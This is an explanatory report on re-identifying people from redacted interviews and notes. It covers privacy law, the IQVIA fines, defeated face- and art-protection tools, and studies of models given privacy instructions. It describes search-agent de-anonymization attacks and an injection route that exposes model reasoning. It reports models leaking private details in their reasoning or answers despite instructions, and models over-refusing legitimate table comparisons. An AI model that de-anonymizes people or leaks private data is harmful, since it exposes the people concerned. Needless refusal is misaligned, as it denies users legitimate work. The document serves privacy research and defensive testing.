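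Hellemans and colleagues describe how the University of California, San Francisco, has worked this way on a large scale, using Philter, a free rule-based tool, to give more than 600 researchers access to over 130 million notes from 2.75 million patients. Outside auditors found no remaining identifiers other than dates, and estimated that shifted dates left fewer than 0.025% of patients at risk. That could still be almost 700 people, a reasonable risk when the university knows every reader but a much greater one if the notes were on the open web.

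A hospital that adopts an automated redaction tool should first have people mark the identifiers in a few hundred of its own notes, including some from every department that will contribute. Combining detectors, as Maier did, can catch more names if researchers can accept the extra deletions.

### Publishing to everyone

Once a text is public, the attacker can be anyone, including Helen's colleagues and strangers using models that don't exist yet. A publisher can take down its own copy but not the copies other people have made, so one missed clue can identify someone permanently.

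Automated redaction may be enough for texts that contain almost nothing anybody could look up, such as a complaint about a broken printer. For interviews, the best evidence comes from AURA, which used a search agent to find the revealing details. It left up to seven of the 53 matched people identifiable, depending on the version and the attacker. A publisher that had promised anonymity to all 1,250 interviewees would have broken that promise to up to seven of them.

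The publisher can also show Helen the redacted interview before releasing it. She knows her colleagues would recognize the story about the river, and a model can't learn that from the web if nobody wrote about it. But she may not know what a search agent could find, so her approval can't replace a technical test. Publishing only short extracts also helps, because an attacker gets fewer details to combine. If the interview is useful only in full, controlled access is safer.

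### Attacking your own text first

A redactor can test a text by trying to identify the person in it before anyone else does. Unlike the outside researchers who attacked the Anthropic interviews, the redactor knows the right answer and can score the attack. For Helen's interview, a reasonable check would go like this:

1. Give the redacted interview to a search agent, tell it to find the speaker, and record which clues it follows.
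2. Ask several models the same question with web search turned off, in case one recognizes the person from its training data.
3. Repeat the attacks a few times, since the results vary.
4. Rewrite the passages that helped, then attack the new version with at least one model that played no part in the rewriting.

The cost is modest. Running Lermen and colleagues' agent took $1 to $4 per person, so one attack on each of 1,250 interviews would cost at most $5,000. The redactor needs either permission to send the texts and searches to outside companies or its own models and documents to run the attack with.

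Regulators encourage such tests. In its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, tells organizations to document them. In one example, a company discovers a way to re-identify people in data it wants to share with a business partner. The partner couldn't carry out the attack itself but could easily hire someone who can, so the company has to take the attack into account. California requires businesses that hold de-identified data to promise not to re-identify anyone, but makes an exception for testing, as Rijo notes.

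Redacted text needs more work if an attack on it succeeds, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the text is safe. The model may have refused to help, or the attacker may have lacked information that a colleague or data broker has. The result also becomes outdated as models improve.

Testing only a sample can also miss identifiable people. If an attack fails on all n texts in a random sample, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. With n = 100, that is 3%, because an attack that works 3% of the time would still fail 100 times in a row about once in 20 tries (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). In a collection of 1,250 interviews, about 37 people could therefore be identifiable even if the attack failed on all 100 interviews tested. Attacking every text is better, since each attack costs so little.

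### What the law counts as anonymous

The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, doesn't apply to anonymous information. Under Recital 26, people are identifiable if somebody could identify them by means "reasonably likely" to be used, given the cost, time and technology available. The risk of identification has to be insignificant in practice, but not zero, under draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which follow the EU's Court of Justice on this point. The guidelines date from July 2026 and were open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

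Under the guidelines, data is anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other information about the same person, or infer something about that person from it. If the data fails any of these three criteria, its owner has to examine whether that failure allows anyone to identify a person.

Redacted interviews will often fail the first criterion, because hardly any two people tell the same story. Whether the redaction is good enough then depends on who might read the interviews and what those readers could find out. In a case about a press release, the Court of Justice considered what investigative journalists could discover, since the release was meant for journalists. The EDPB's list of possible attackers also includes friends, colleagues, criminals and intelligence agencies, though not all of them matter in every case. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would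 want to identify the person, because motives are hard to prove and can change. A contract that forbids re-identification helps, but it doesn't count as a legal prohibition. The EDPB expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of attacks.

A collection is anonymous only if everyone in it is protected, so an attack can count as successful even if it identifies just one person. That is hard to reconcile with the view of d'Entremont and colleagues, who considered the risk in Google's search data insignificant after re-identifying about 93 people. For an attack to count, however, the attacker must have good reason to believe the result. In the EDPB's example, an attack that infers the salaries of a company's employees isn't effective enough to count, because only one salary is right and the attacker can't tell which. An attacker with 45 correct names mixed with 1,000 wrong ones would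 probably fall short for the same reason.

Data can also be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, sent an outside firm comments from shareholders and creditors, with codes in place of names. In September 2025, the Court of Justice accepted that such data may not be personal for a recipient who can't identify the commenters. But the SRB could identify them when it collected the comments, so it still had to tell them who would receive the data.

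The ruling helps hospitals that share notes with an independent research institute. The EDPB would judge whether the notes are anonymous for the institute by what the institute can find out, even though the hospital can still identify every patient. The ruling does less for prompt filters, because when a company only processes data on a customer's behalf, the EDPB judges the data by what the customer knows. If Helen's clinic hires a chatbot company on those terms, the filtered prompts remain personal data for both, because the clinic can restore the names.

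In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the holder-by-holder approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, data wouldn't become personal for an organization merely because a later recipient could identify someone. But the EDPB's guidelines, which still use the GDPR's existing definition, consider data personal for both the organization and the recipient if the organization is likely to pass it to someone who may be able to identify people.

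The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, lets hospitals de-identify records either by removing 18 kinds of identifier or by having an expert document that the risk of re-identification is very small. Rijo explains that the list of identifiers is very specific. Dates must be removed except for the year, ages over 89 become "90 or older", and the first three digits of a ZIP code can stay only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Hospitals can check this with software, which makes the list attractive for automated redaction.

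Removing the 18 identifiers on HIPAA's list would not remove a patient's account of the night the clinic flooded. HIPAA also requires that the hospital not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone. This discourages hospitals from testing whether patients can be identified from their redacted notes, because a hospital that never tests can honestly say it doesn't know, while one that identifies a patient can't rely on the list for that note without further changes. Expert judgment avoids this problem if the expert considers what a search agent could do, but it costs more.

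Britain's ICO judges anonymity by what a motivated intruder could find out. Krčo and colleagues note that the ICO's recent guidance explicitly requires organizations to consider the risk from language models. This makes the test much harder to pass than it was a few years ago, so an organization that last tested its texts with a person and a search engine should test them again.

### The IQVIA decisions

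Two decisions in 2026 about IQVIA, which analyses health data for drug companies and other clients, show how regulators judge claims of anonymity. The records were mostly structured data rather than long texts, and neither decision depended on an attack by AI.

France's regulator, CNIL, fined IQVIA's French subsidiary €5 million in May. CNIL's *Health data* (2026) describes two databases, one supplied by about 14,000 pharmacies and the other by several thousand doctors, which together covered tens of millions of people. After the SRB ruling, IQVIA argued that the data was anonymous and that privacy law didn't apply. CNIL rejected this because each patient had a unique code, the records were very detailed, and someone could combine them with public information. It also noted that before the ruling IQVIA had never disputed that the data was personal, and that it had itself applied for permission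 to process it.

Italy's regulator fined IQVIA's Italian subsidiary €7 million in September over the records of about a million patients of 800 family doctors. Each patient kept the same code over time, according to the EDPB's summary of the decision, *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*. The records also included year of birth, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and location data, which made it possible to single out patients and potentially re-identify them by reasonable means. If IQVIA wants to continue, it has 120 days to comply with the GDPR, or the doctors must anonymize the records themselves. According to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026), the company has reserved the right to appeal.

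IQVIA had commissioned a risk assessment based on k-anonymity, which gave a final risk value of 3, and the company called this low. Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, explains that the Italian regulator rejected this argument because k-anonymity considers only some of the details in a record. A patient who shares a birth year, sex and region with many others may still be the only one with a particular series of prescriptions.

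The SRB ruling didn't help in Italy either. Rijo (2026) reports in *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* that IQVIA paid for the software that extracted the records from the doctors' computers. The regulator therefore held IQVIA responsible from the moment of collection and, according to Hennis, refused to treat it as a mere recipient of coded data.

The Italian database also contained direct identifiers for about 3,370 patients, or about one in 300, along with health information for about 3,080 of them. Doctors had typed these details into free-text fields, and according to Hennis, IQVIA hadn't checked what its software extracted from those fields. A basic search for names and tax codes would probably have found many of these cases.

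The objection to the permanent code also matters for tools like TIDE 2.0, because a false name that stays the same in all of a patient's notes works much like IQVIA's code. The consistent name lets researchers follow an illness over several years, but it also lets an attacker collect everything the notes reveal about one person. An EU hospital would be unwise to assume that such notes are anonymous, even if every real name has been removed.

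It can still share them lawfully if it treats them as personal data, with a legal basis, proper security and clear information for patients. The regulators fined IQVIA largely for failing to meet such requirements. Redaction can therefore be good enough as one of several protections, even if it doesn't take the data outside privacy law.

### Can an anonymous text become personal again?

In the EU, anonymous data can probably become personal again. The EDPB's draft says this happens when the likelihood of identification rises to a significant level. Whoever processes the data from then on is accountable under the GDPR. The test has always covered both the technology available at the time and reasonably foreseeable developments. A publisher releasing interviews today can hardly call better search agents unforeseeable, so the EDPB recommends leaving a safety margin.

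This doesn't necessarily make the original release unlawful. The draft implies that if a university properly anonymized an interview in 2015, its duties change when identification becomes realistic. The university might then have to take the interview down or restrict access. So might other organizations that had copied it, including many the university has never heard of.

It is less clear how anyone would notice the change. The EDPB calls regular reassessment good practice, but it doesn't expect organizations to repeat assessments made under its predecessor's 2014 guidance. An archive could follow that advice and still hold interviews that a current model can trace to a person. The EDPB's interpretation is also only a draft, and courts may disagree about when a risk becomes significant.

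HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers doesn't change when models improve. Unless the hospital learns of the risk, a medical note that met HIPAA's requirements ten years ago may still meet them today, even if a search agent could now identify the patient. An expert's judgment is easier to update, because the expert can limit it to a certain period or group of readers and try again to identify patients from the notes before the hospital renews access.

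## Does AI favour those who hide or those who search?

Better language models help redactors find revealing details and help attackers exploit the ones that remain. Which side gains more depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. The idea comes from the study of war, where it described how easily one country could seize another's territory, and researchers now also apply it to cyberattacks. Each kind of attack has its own balance, so the same technology can favour attackers in one area and defenders in another.

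### When both sides get better tools

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides invest more. One of their measures divides what the defender spends by the least an attacker must spend to reach a given level of success, so a higher number means an easier attack. If a company spends $3 million on security and an attacker can still break in for $1 million, the balance is 3.

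The balance between those who hide and those who search can shift even if both sides increase their spending at the same rate. For example, a wall along half a border gives little protection, because an army can go around it. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but gives far more than twice the protection.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found a similar effect in a simple model of software flaws. A program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the average number that only the attacker knows about is

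A × (N − D) / N

For a program with ten flaws and two equally good searchers, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows about |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

Better tools help the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps the defender. The defender also benefits when both sides use similar tools, since they then tend to find the same flaws.

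Four conditions are together enough to produce this pattern:

- Full protection at any one point stops attacks there.
- The defender can eventually protect every point.
- Until then, the attacker can find gaps.
- An attack that gets through anywhere does real damage, and one that fails everywhere does none.

Redaction meets most of these conditions if we treat revealing clues as the flaws. Deleting a clue removes it permanently, and one missed clue can be enough to identify somebody. But a redactor can rarely remove every clue without deleting most of the interview, so redaction may never reach the bottom row of the table, even with better tools.

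The model also lets each side search only once. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that adding rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, though they hadn't explored this in depth. Extra rounds probably do matter for redaction, because an attacker can return later with a better tool. Suppose the redactor removes five of ten clues and publishes. An equally good attacker finds, on average, 2.5 of the five that remain. A later attacker who can find every clue gets all five, when it is too late to redact them.

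### The case for each side

Optimists can point out that redactors have access to the same models as attackers and know more, because they see the original text and know whom it is about, while attackers see only what is left. Redactors can also try the attack on the redacted text before publishing it, and can decide not to publish. Testing the text this way seems to be the main reason AURA protected people better than earlier rewriting methods.

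Lermen and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think models make attacks much cheaper, even if they don't necessarily find more than a skilled investigator would. They write that the only defence that generally worked for structured data, such as the Netflix ratings, was not to release it, and they think releasing text needs similar reconsideration.

AI has helped attackers more than defenders. A forum user who wants to hide would have to go through years of posts, and even then couldn't delete other people's copies. Someone publishing interviews faces a smaller financial disadvantage, because rehearsing an attack costs about as much as carrying one out. The greater loss is the content that the redactor has to remove. The redactor also has to protect everyone in the collection, whereas an attacker can often settle for whoever is easiest to find.

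The two views apply to different cases. A university with unpublished interviews has all the advantages the optimists describe. The forum user has almost none of them, because their posts are already public. The university also loses most of its advantages once it releases the interviews.

### Why nobody can patch a released text

If a university learns that a redacted interview can be traced to the person interviewed, it can replace its own copy but not the ones people have already downloaded. The original redaction therefore has to withstand every model that anyone later uses on those copies. A software company that learns of a flaw, by contrast, can send out a patch that protects its customers from then on.

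Suppose, with invented numbers, that a university publishes 1,000 interviews. The best attacker that year can identify the speaker in 1% of them, and this share doubles each year as attackers improve. A company with 1,000 servers faces attackers who improve just as fast, but it patches the servers every year with equally good tools, so only 1% remain open to attack.

| Year | Interviews an attacker can identify | Servers open to attack |
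|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 80 | 10 |
| 5 | 160 | 10 |

Patching a server doesn't undo an earlier theft. If a random 1% of the 1,000 servers is open to attack each year, attackers could have broken into about 49 different servers by the end of year 5 (1,000 × (1 − 0.99^5)), which is still less than a third of the number of identifiable interviews.

Better redaction helps only the texts published after it is developed. If the university publishes another 1,000 interviews every year, always with redaction that lets the current attacker identify only 1% of the people in them, the newest batch in year 5 has 10 identifiable people. But the older batches now have 20, 40, 80 and 160, so the total is 310.

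To have no more than 10 identifiable people among the first 1,000 interviews in year 5, the university would have to start with less than one (10/16). It could test every interview against the best current model and find that the model identifies nobody, but it still wouldn't know how much margin it had, and the next model might identify nobody or 20 people.

The real rate of improvement is unknown, and it can't keep doubling for long. Some interviews contain nothing anyone could look up, and being identified may harm Helen less once she has retired. But some evidence suggests the effect is large. In AgentDoxx, Kimi K3 named almost five times as many people as the older GPT-4.1 Mini after the same redaction. The risk can also grow without better models, for example if a local newspaper puts its archive online, including a report about the flooded clinic.

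Controlled access makes interviews more like the servers, because the owner can redact the interviews again with better tools, as long as nobody has taken a copy.

### Cloaking faces

Tools that protect photographs from face recognition have been losing to later models since 2020. *Fawkes* (2020) describes software that lets people make tiny changes, called cloaks, to their photos before posting them. A face recognition model trained on the cloaked photos learns misleading features for each person, so it should fail to recognize them in an ordinary photo, such as one from a security camera. *Fawkes* reports protection of more than 95%, regardless of how the model was trained. By April 2021, people had downloaded the software 500,000 times.

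In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photos of 530 celebrities. They cloaked all the training photos of one celebrity at a time and averaged the results for 20 celebrities. The cloaks worked against an older recognition model, which misidentified 8% of ordinary test photos when the person's training photos were uncloaked and 55% to 77% when they were cloaked.

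Both tools were public, so the researchers then cloaked other people's photos themselves and trained the model to treat the cloaked and original versions as the same face. The model then made no more errors on people who used cloaks than on anyone else. The researchers also used a separate detector, which found cloaked photos with 99.8% precision and recall, so a cloak could even draw attention to its user.

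The other way to defeat cloaks was to wait for new recognition models. Neither the original July 2020 version of Fawkes nor an April 2021 update worked against MagFace, a recognition model published in March 2021. LowKey worked against MagFace, but not against a recognition model that the researchers made from CLIP, an OpenAI image model released in the same month as LowKey. Nobody had trained MagFace or CLIP to defeat cloaks.

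Updating Fawkes didn't protect people who had used the old version. One recognition model failed every time when all of a person's photos had the new cloak, but only 6% of the time when half still had the old one. The university's older batches have the same problem. Most people are worse off because they already have uncloaked photos online, and a single uncloaked photo greatly weakened the protection.

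Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race, because people can't change a cloaked photo once it has been scraped. They also worry that cloaks give a false sense of security, leading some people to post photos they would otherwise have kept private. Their test used clean celebrity photos and only one protected person at a time, which probably made recognition easier. But they counted only the model's top match, whereas the police might be satisfied with a list of 50 candidates.

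### Protecting artists' styles

Artists face a similar problem, because anyone with a few of their pictures can adapt an image model to produce new ones in the same style. Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago, makes changes to a picture that people hardly notice but that mislead the model about its style. In an example from the Glaze Project, the model treats a realistic charcoal portrait as an abstract painting in the style of Jackson Pollock. The developers wrote in *Glaze* (2023) that they were "under no illusion" that the tool would stay future-proof, but hoped to give artists some protection until the law caught up.

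In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested the protection tools Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on the work of ten artists. For each artist, they adapted one image model to protected pictures and another to unprotected ones, then asked people which model's imitations were better. People would prefer the imitations from protected pictures half the time if the protection made no difference, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

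With Glaze, people preferred forgeries made from protected art 30% of the time, even though the researchers had not tried to remove the protection. The developers' own tests implied 10% at most, probably because the researchers adapted the model with a different standard script. An artist has no control over which script a forger uses.

The best attack added random noise to the protected pictures and then ran them through image-enlarging software, which removes such noise. This raised the median to more than 40% for all three tools. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and for living artists whose work hardly appeared in the model's training data (43.5%). The software was already available when the protection tools came out, so forgers could have used it from the start. The judges were online workers, because most of the artists the researchers approached didn't want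 to take part. Hönig and colleagues argue that ordinary people's opinions matter too, since they might buy the imitations.

In its reply, the Glaze Project confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on the second. It objected that the attack also destroys details of the original picture, especially in faces and textured art. The project released version 2.1 with better protection against the attack, but that version can't protect pictures that forgers have already saved.

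The two teams disagree most about whether imperfect protection is worth having. The Glaze developers compare their tool to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers keep finding ways around them. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because an updated spam filter can stop future spam, but artists who re-upload their pictures with a new version of Glaze can't recall the old copies.

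The developers are still right that a delay can be valuable. An artist who keeps getting commissions for another two years benefits, even if imitation becomes easy after that. Helen would gain less from a delay, because her employer could still find out in two years what she said about her work. Both need to know that the protection may be temporary. The Glaze Project says so on its website, but Hönig and colleagues point out that artists have no way to check how well Glaze protects their own style.

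### Where the contest stands now

NightShade goes further than Glaze. It is meant to damage models that train on a protected picture by making them associate the artist's style with unrelated things, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say*. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) used the public protection tools to make training examples, much as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had done with cloaks. Its model learned to recognize the changes these tools make and subtract them. It detected 99.98% of the pictures protected with NightShade and raised no false alarms on unprotected ones. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of the researchers, says on the project's website that the work is a chance to "co-evolve defenses", which could help with future pictures.

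An attacker may no longer need special software. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, gave protected images to ordinary image models with instructions such as "Denoise the image". This weakened or removed the protection in eight case studies covering artists' styles, faces and hidden watermarks. More capable models generally removed more of the protection.

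One case study used Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist. The researchers adapted an image model to these paintings and had other software guess the style of its pictures. Van Gogh was among the top three guesses for only 1.3% of the pictures. Cleaning the paintings first with a purpose-built attack raised this to 48.2%, and cleaning them instead with FLUX, an ordinary image model, raised it to 74.6%.

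The same study's user test is weak evidence that LightShed fails against Mist. Participants clearly preferred images made without any protection or attack to those made after LightShed had attacked Mist's protection, but there were only 15 participants. They also showed no significant preference for unprotected images over Mist-protected ones, so there may have been little protection to remove.

Pleimling and colleagues also let the defender rehearse the attack, as AURA does for text. They changed a face protection tool so that it ran the image model after each step and adjusted the cloak in response. The attack still succeeded 83% of the time on 17 images whose protection it had already defeated. The rehearsal made the tool's calculations unstable, and a better design might protect images better. But rehearsal probably also has a more basic advantage in text, where AURA can remove a clue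 it finds, while a cloak has to leave the picture looking the same to people.

For now, the attackers are ahead. The most promising defence Pleimling and colleagues found was a watermarking method that hides its signal in the broad shapes of an image instead of the fine detail, but trimming 0.7% of the picture destroyed the watermark.

Some efforts rely on rules instead. Plunkett (2026) reports in *ArtStation Has New Owners* that the new owners of ArtStation, a website where artists show their work, are making protection against AI training the default. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also put their hope in laws against invasive face recognition. Unlike a cloak, a law can be updated to protect pictures that are already online, but it won't stop a forger who ignores it.

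### What decides who gains

AI can help either side, and which one it favours depends largely on who has to commit first. Someone who posts a cloaked photo can't change it, while the company that collects it can choose a better model later. The order is reversed for someone who alters their appearance to fool a camera, because they can study a recognition system already in use and adapt to it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that this favours the person hiding.

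It also matters whether the defender deletes information or disguises it. A cloaked photo still shows the face, so a better model can learn to recognise it. But if a redactor removes the name of Helen's town and nothing else in the interview points to it, no later model can recover the town from the text alone. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues didn't test tools that remove or replace the whole face, and their argument doesn't cover such tools. The image results are therefore stronger evidence against planting false details, or rewording a clue until one model misses it, than against deleting the clue.

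Redactors do best when they can keep control of the copies, when readers need only a small part of the text, or when the secret matters only for a short time. Attackers gain most from long, detailed texts that anyone can download, particularly if the speakers have a growing public record.

These cases show that giving both sides the same models doesn't always keep them evenly matched. They don't show that AI favours attackers in general, because many defenders can respond to new attacks. For software, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the defender to win in the long run if automated tools can find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. A company can keep using those tools after releasing its software, but a publisher can't edit copies of an interview that other people already have.

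Broad historical trends can't settle the question either. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that new technology seldom shifts the balance, citing as partial evidence that the rate of deaths in conflict shows no clear long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. The death rate wouldn't reflect the kind of change described here, since many people could lose their anonymity without anyone being killed.

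The experiments on images and interviews measure how often an attack works when researchers try it, but not how often anyone tries it outside a laboratory. Easier attacks will probably be more common, but a forger may have no interest in a particular artist, and nobody may ever look for Helen.

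## Can a model keep identities out of its own answers?

Nobody can take back a redacted text once others have copied it, but most attackers now rely on a model to work out who it is about. A developer can tell its model not to identify anyone, have a second model check its output, or watch how customers use the model. These measures prevent many identifications, especially unrequested ones, but do little against someone who runs a model without them.

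### Telling a model not to identify people

In AgentDoxx, the test on interviews with known answers, Wen and Li also tried a privacy instruction, telling the attacking models not to "identify, infer, or reconstruct the real-world identity of any individual" described in the text, and to avoid "any behavior that could facilitate de-anonymization or re-identification". The attack still required the models to name the interviewee, so they could not follow both instructions.

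Mean accuracy across the twelve configurations fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a bigger drop than any method of editing the interviews achieved. The table leaves out GPT-4.1 Mini without search, which rarely found anyone. The last two columns show how many of the 143 answers named nobody, and the share of those where the right name had already appeared in the model's search results.

| Model | Accuracy without instruction | Accuracy with instruction | Answers naming nobody | Right name already found |
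|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning | 95.1% | 0% | 143 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 0% | 139 | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 90.2% | 2.1% | 140 | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 133 | 28% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 84.6% | 11.2% | 92 | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | 86.0% | 13.3% | 124 | 67% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 97.2% | 24.5% | 103 | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini with search | 42.0% | 38.5% | 8 | 12% |
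| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% | 4 | 25% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% | 71 | 37% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 61.5% | 58.0% | 11 | 27% |

Overall, the model had already retrieved the name in 37% of the answers that withheld it. In one case, the model put the person's real name into two of its eight searches, received eight pages that named them, and then returned an empty list of candidates. The instruction did change how the models searched, since the right name came up in 43.8% of all attempts, down from 76.6%.

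An answer can identify someone without naming them. Of the answers that named nobody, 58% still described the person in detail, for example by occupation, employer and field of research. A model asked about Helen might decline to name her but say that she is a nurse in her forties at the Alder Falls clinic that flooded. Anyone could then learn her name with one phone call. A reader can also identify someone by combining answers that each look harmless.

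Two models with the same score can pose quite different risks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Terra at its highest reasoning setting both scored 0%, but Gemini described the person in 99% of the answers where it named nobody, while Terra gave no details in 94% of such answers. Wen and Li conclude that tests have to cover what a model retrieves as well as its final answer.

### Do more capable models obey better?

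The results for Terra and Llama 4 Maverick suggest that they do. Terra went from naming almost everyone to naming nobody, while Llama went from 61 correct names to 68, a small rise that is probably due to chance. The three weakest configurations with search changed little.

Among the stronger models, though, capability poorly predicts how well a model keeps identities out of its answers. Eight configurations scored above 84% without the instruction and from 0% to 50.3% with it. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3 were equally good attackers, but with the instruction, Gemini named 72 people and Kimi named 10.

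Reasoning seems to matter more. With the instruction in place, GPT-5 Mini named 58.0% of the people at its minimal reasoning setting and 11.2% at its high setting. Terra named 13.3% without reasoning and 0% with a lot of it. A model that reasons first can detect that its two instructions conflict before it starts searching. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Terra without it followed the instruction better than GLM-5.3 Flash did with it. How each company trained its models to rank conflicting instructions probably matters too, but a test with one wording of the instruction can't separate these causes.

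The weaker models that did not follow the instruction also named many uninvolved people. Llama named somebody in 139 of its 143 answers, and 71 of those answers contained only wrong names. When Kimi K3, DeepSeek, Gemini 3.7 Flash or Terra without reasoning did not follow the instruction, their answers always included the right name.

Training models to follow privacy instructions more reliably only helps if the person running the model wants to use those instructions. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone who downloads it decides which instructions it gets. It named 7.0% of the people with the privacy instruction and 97.2% without it. Moonshot AI, which developed the model, can't add the instruction to copies that run on other people's computers.

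### Refusals

Developers can also train a model to refuse such requests whatever its instructions, though people with an open-weight model can train the refusals out. Current models refuse inconsistently. GPT-5 often refused when Krčo and colleagues asked it to guess personal details, but Li and colleagues saw no refusals from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 3 Flash when they asked them to identify the interviewees in redacted Anthropic transcripts.

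Refusals did little to stop Wen and Li's attacks on the same dataset. Asking openly for the interviewee's identity produced 42 of their 43 matches. Their other approach, which never stated the goal, produced 27, including only one person the open request had missed.

Refusals can even make it harder to protect privacy. A university that wants to test its redacted interviews before publishing them makes the same request as an attacker, and the university may mistake a refusal for a sign that the text is safe.

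### What the instruction does to ordinary work

A privacy instruction is most useful when the task doesn't require identifying anyone. Ko and colleagues tested models on pairs of small tables that had one person in common. Claude 4.5 often pointed out that person, even when the user had only asked for an analysis. The researchers then added a privacy instruction. The table below shows how often each model identified the person with and without the instruction, and how well it did the task on a scale from 0 to 1.

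| Request | Claude 4.5 identified | Claude 4.5 task score | GPT-5 identified | GPT-5 task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 |
| Find anyone in both tables | 92% → 7% | 0.98 → 0.82 | 85% → 0% | 0.85 → 0.79 |
| Find a particular customer | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 |

For ordinary analysis, the instruction nearly eliminated the problem, with only a small drawback. A hospital whose analysts upload patient files to a chatbot should probably use such an instruction by default.

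The bottom row is harder to interpret. Ko and colleagues say that Claude refused too much, including legitimate comparisons of the two tables. But the user had asked it to find a person, so part of the fall is the intended effect of the instruction. GPT-5 identified almost nobody and lost little of its task score, which suggests that much of the work didn't require a name. In one test request, the user suspects a customer of posting fake reviews. A company may have good reason to investigate that, but a blanket ban on identifying people would treat its request the same as a stalker's.

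### Names in the model's notes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they follow privacy instructions much less well in the reasoning than in the answer. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models invented user profiles and asked whether to share particular details, such as the user's age when booking a restaurant. The researchers told the models to write placeholders instead of private details in their reasoning. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1% of cases or fewer, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, did so in 5%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of the reasoning texts contained private details from the profiles.

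With more reasoning, models leaked private data less often in their answers but more often in their reasoning. When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for six times as long, the share of answers that leaked nothing rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of reasoning texts with private data rose by about 12. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) reports a similar result in a test where models could piece together sensitive conclusions from scattered information. Turning on reasoning cut leaks in the final answers from 89.4% to 81.4%, but the reasoning included some conclusions that the answer withheld.

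These notes don't always stay hidden. In one of Green and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 refused to give a user's age, then kept reasoning in the visible answer and stated the age. Hidden instructions in a text the model reads can also make it reveal its notes. Someone who runs an open-weight model can usually read the notes and the search results.

*From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) treats leaks of private information in a model's reasoning as a general failure to follow instructions. Its remedy is to train models to follow instructions about their reasoning, using examples unrelated to privacy, such as reasoning in the voice of Albert Einstein. If this works well enough, a model could analyse patient records without copying names into its reasoning. But people who read that reasoning to check for misuse would also have less information.

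### When one model checks another

A company could have a second model read each answer before the user sees it, and a redactor can have one read each text before publication. Either check helps only if the second model detects what the first one missed. Even the same model can be useful in both roles, since GPT-4 hid more in the adversarial loop when it was given its own guesses about the text. But if a model lacks the information that the flood in Alder Falls was in the news, a second copy will lack it too.

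Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. Applied to redaction, p₁ is the share of revealing clues that the redactor misses, p₂ is the share that the checker would miss, and ρ is the correlation between their misses:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part is the overlap one would expect by chance, and the second is the extra overlap because the same clues are hard for both. Suppose the redactor misses 10% of the clues:

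| Checker | Misses on its own | ρ | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Model from another family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Model from the same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Less accurate model from another family | 20% | 0.26 | 5.1% |
| Identical mistakes | 10% | 1 | 10.0% |

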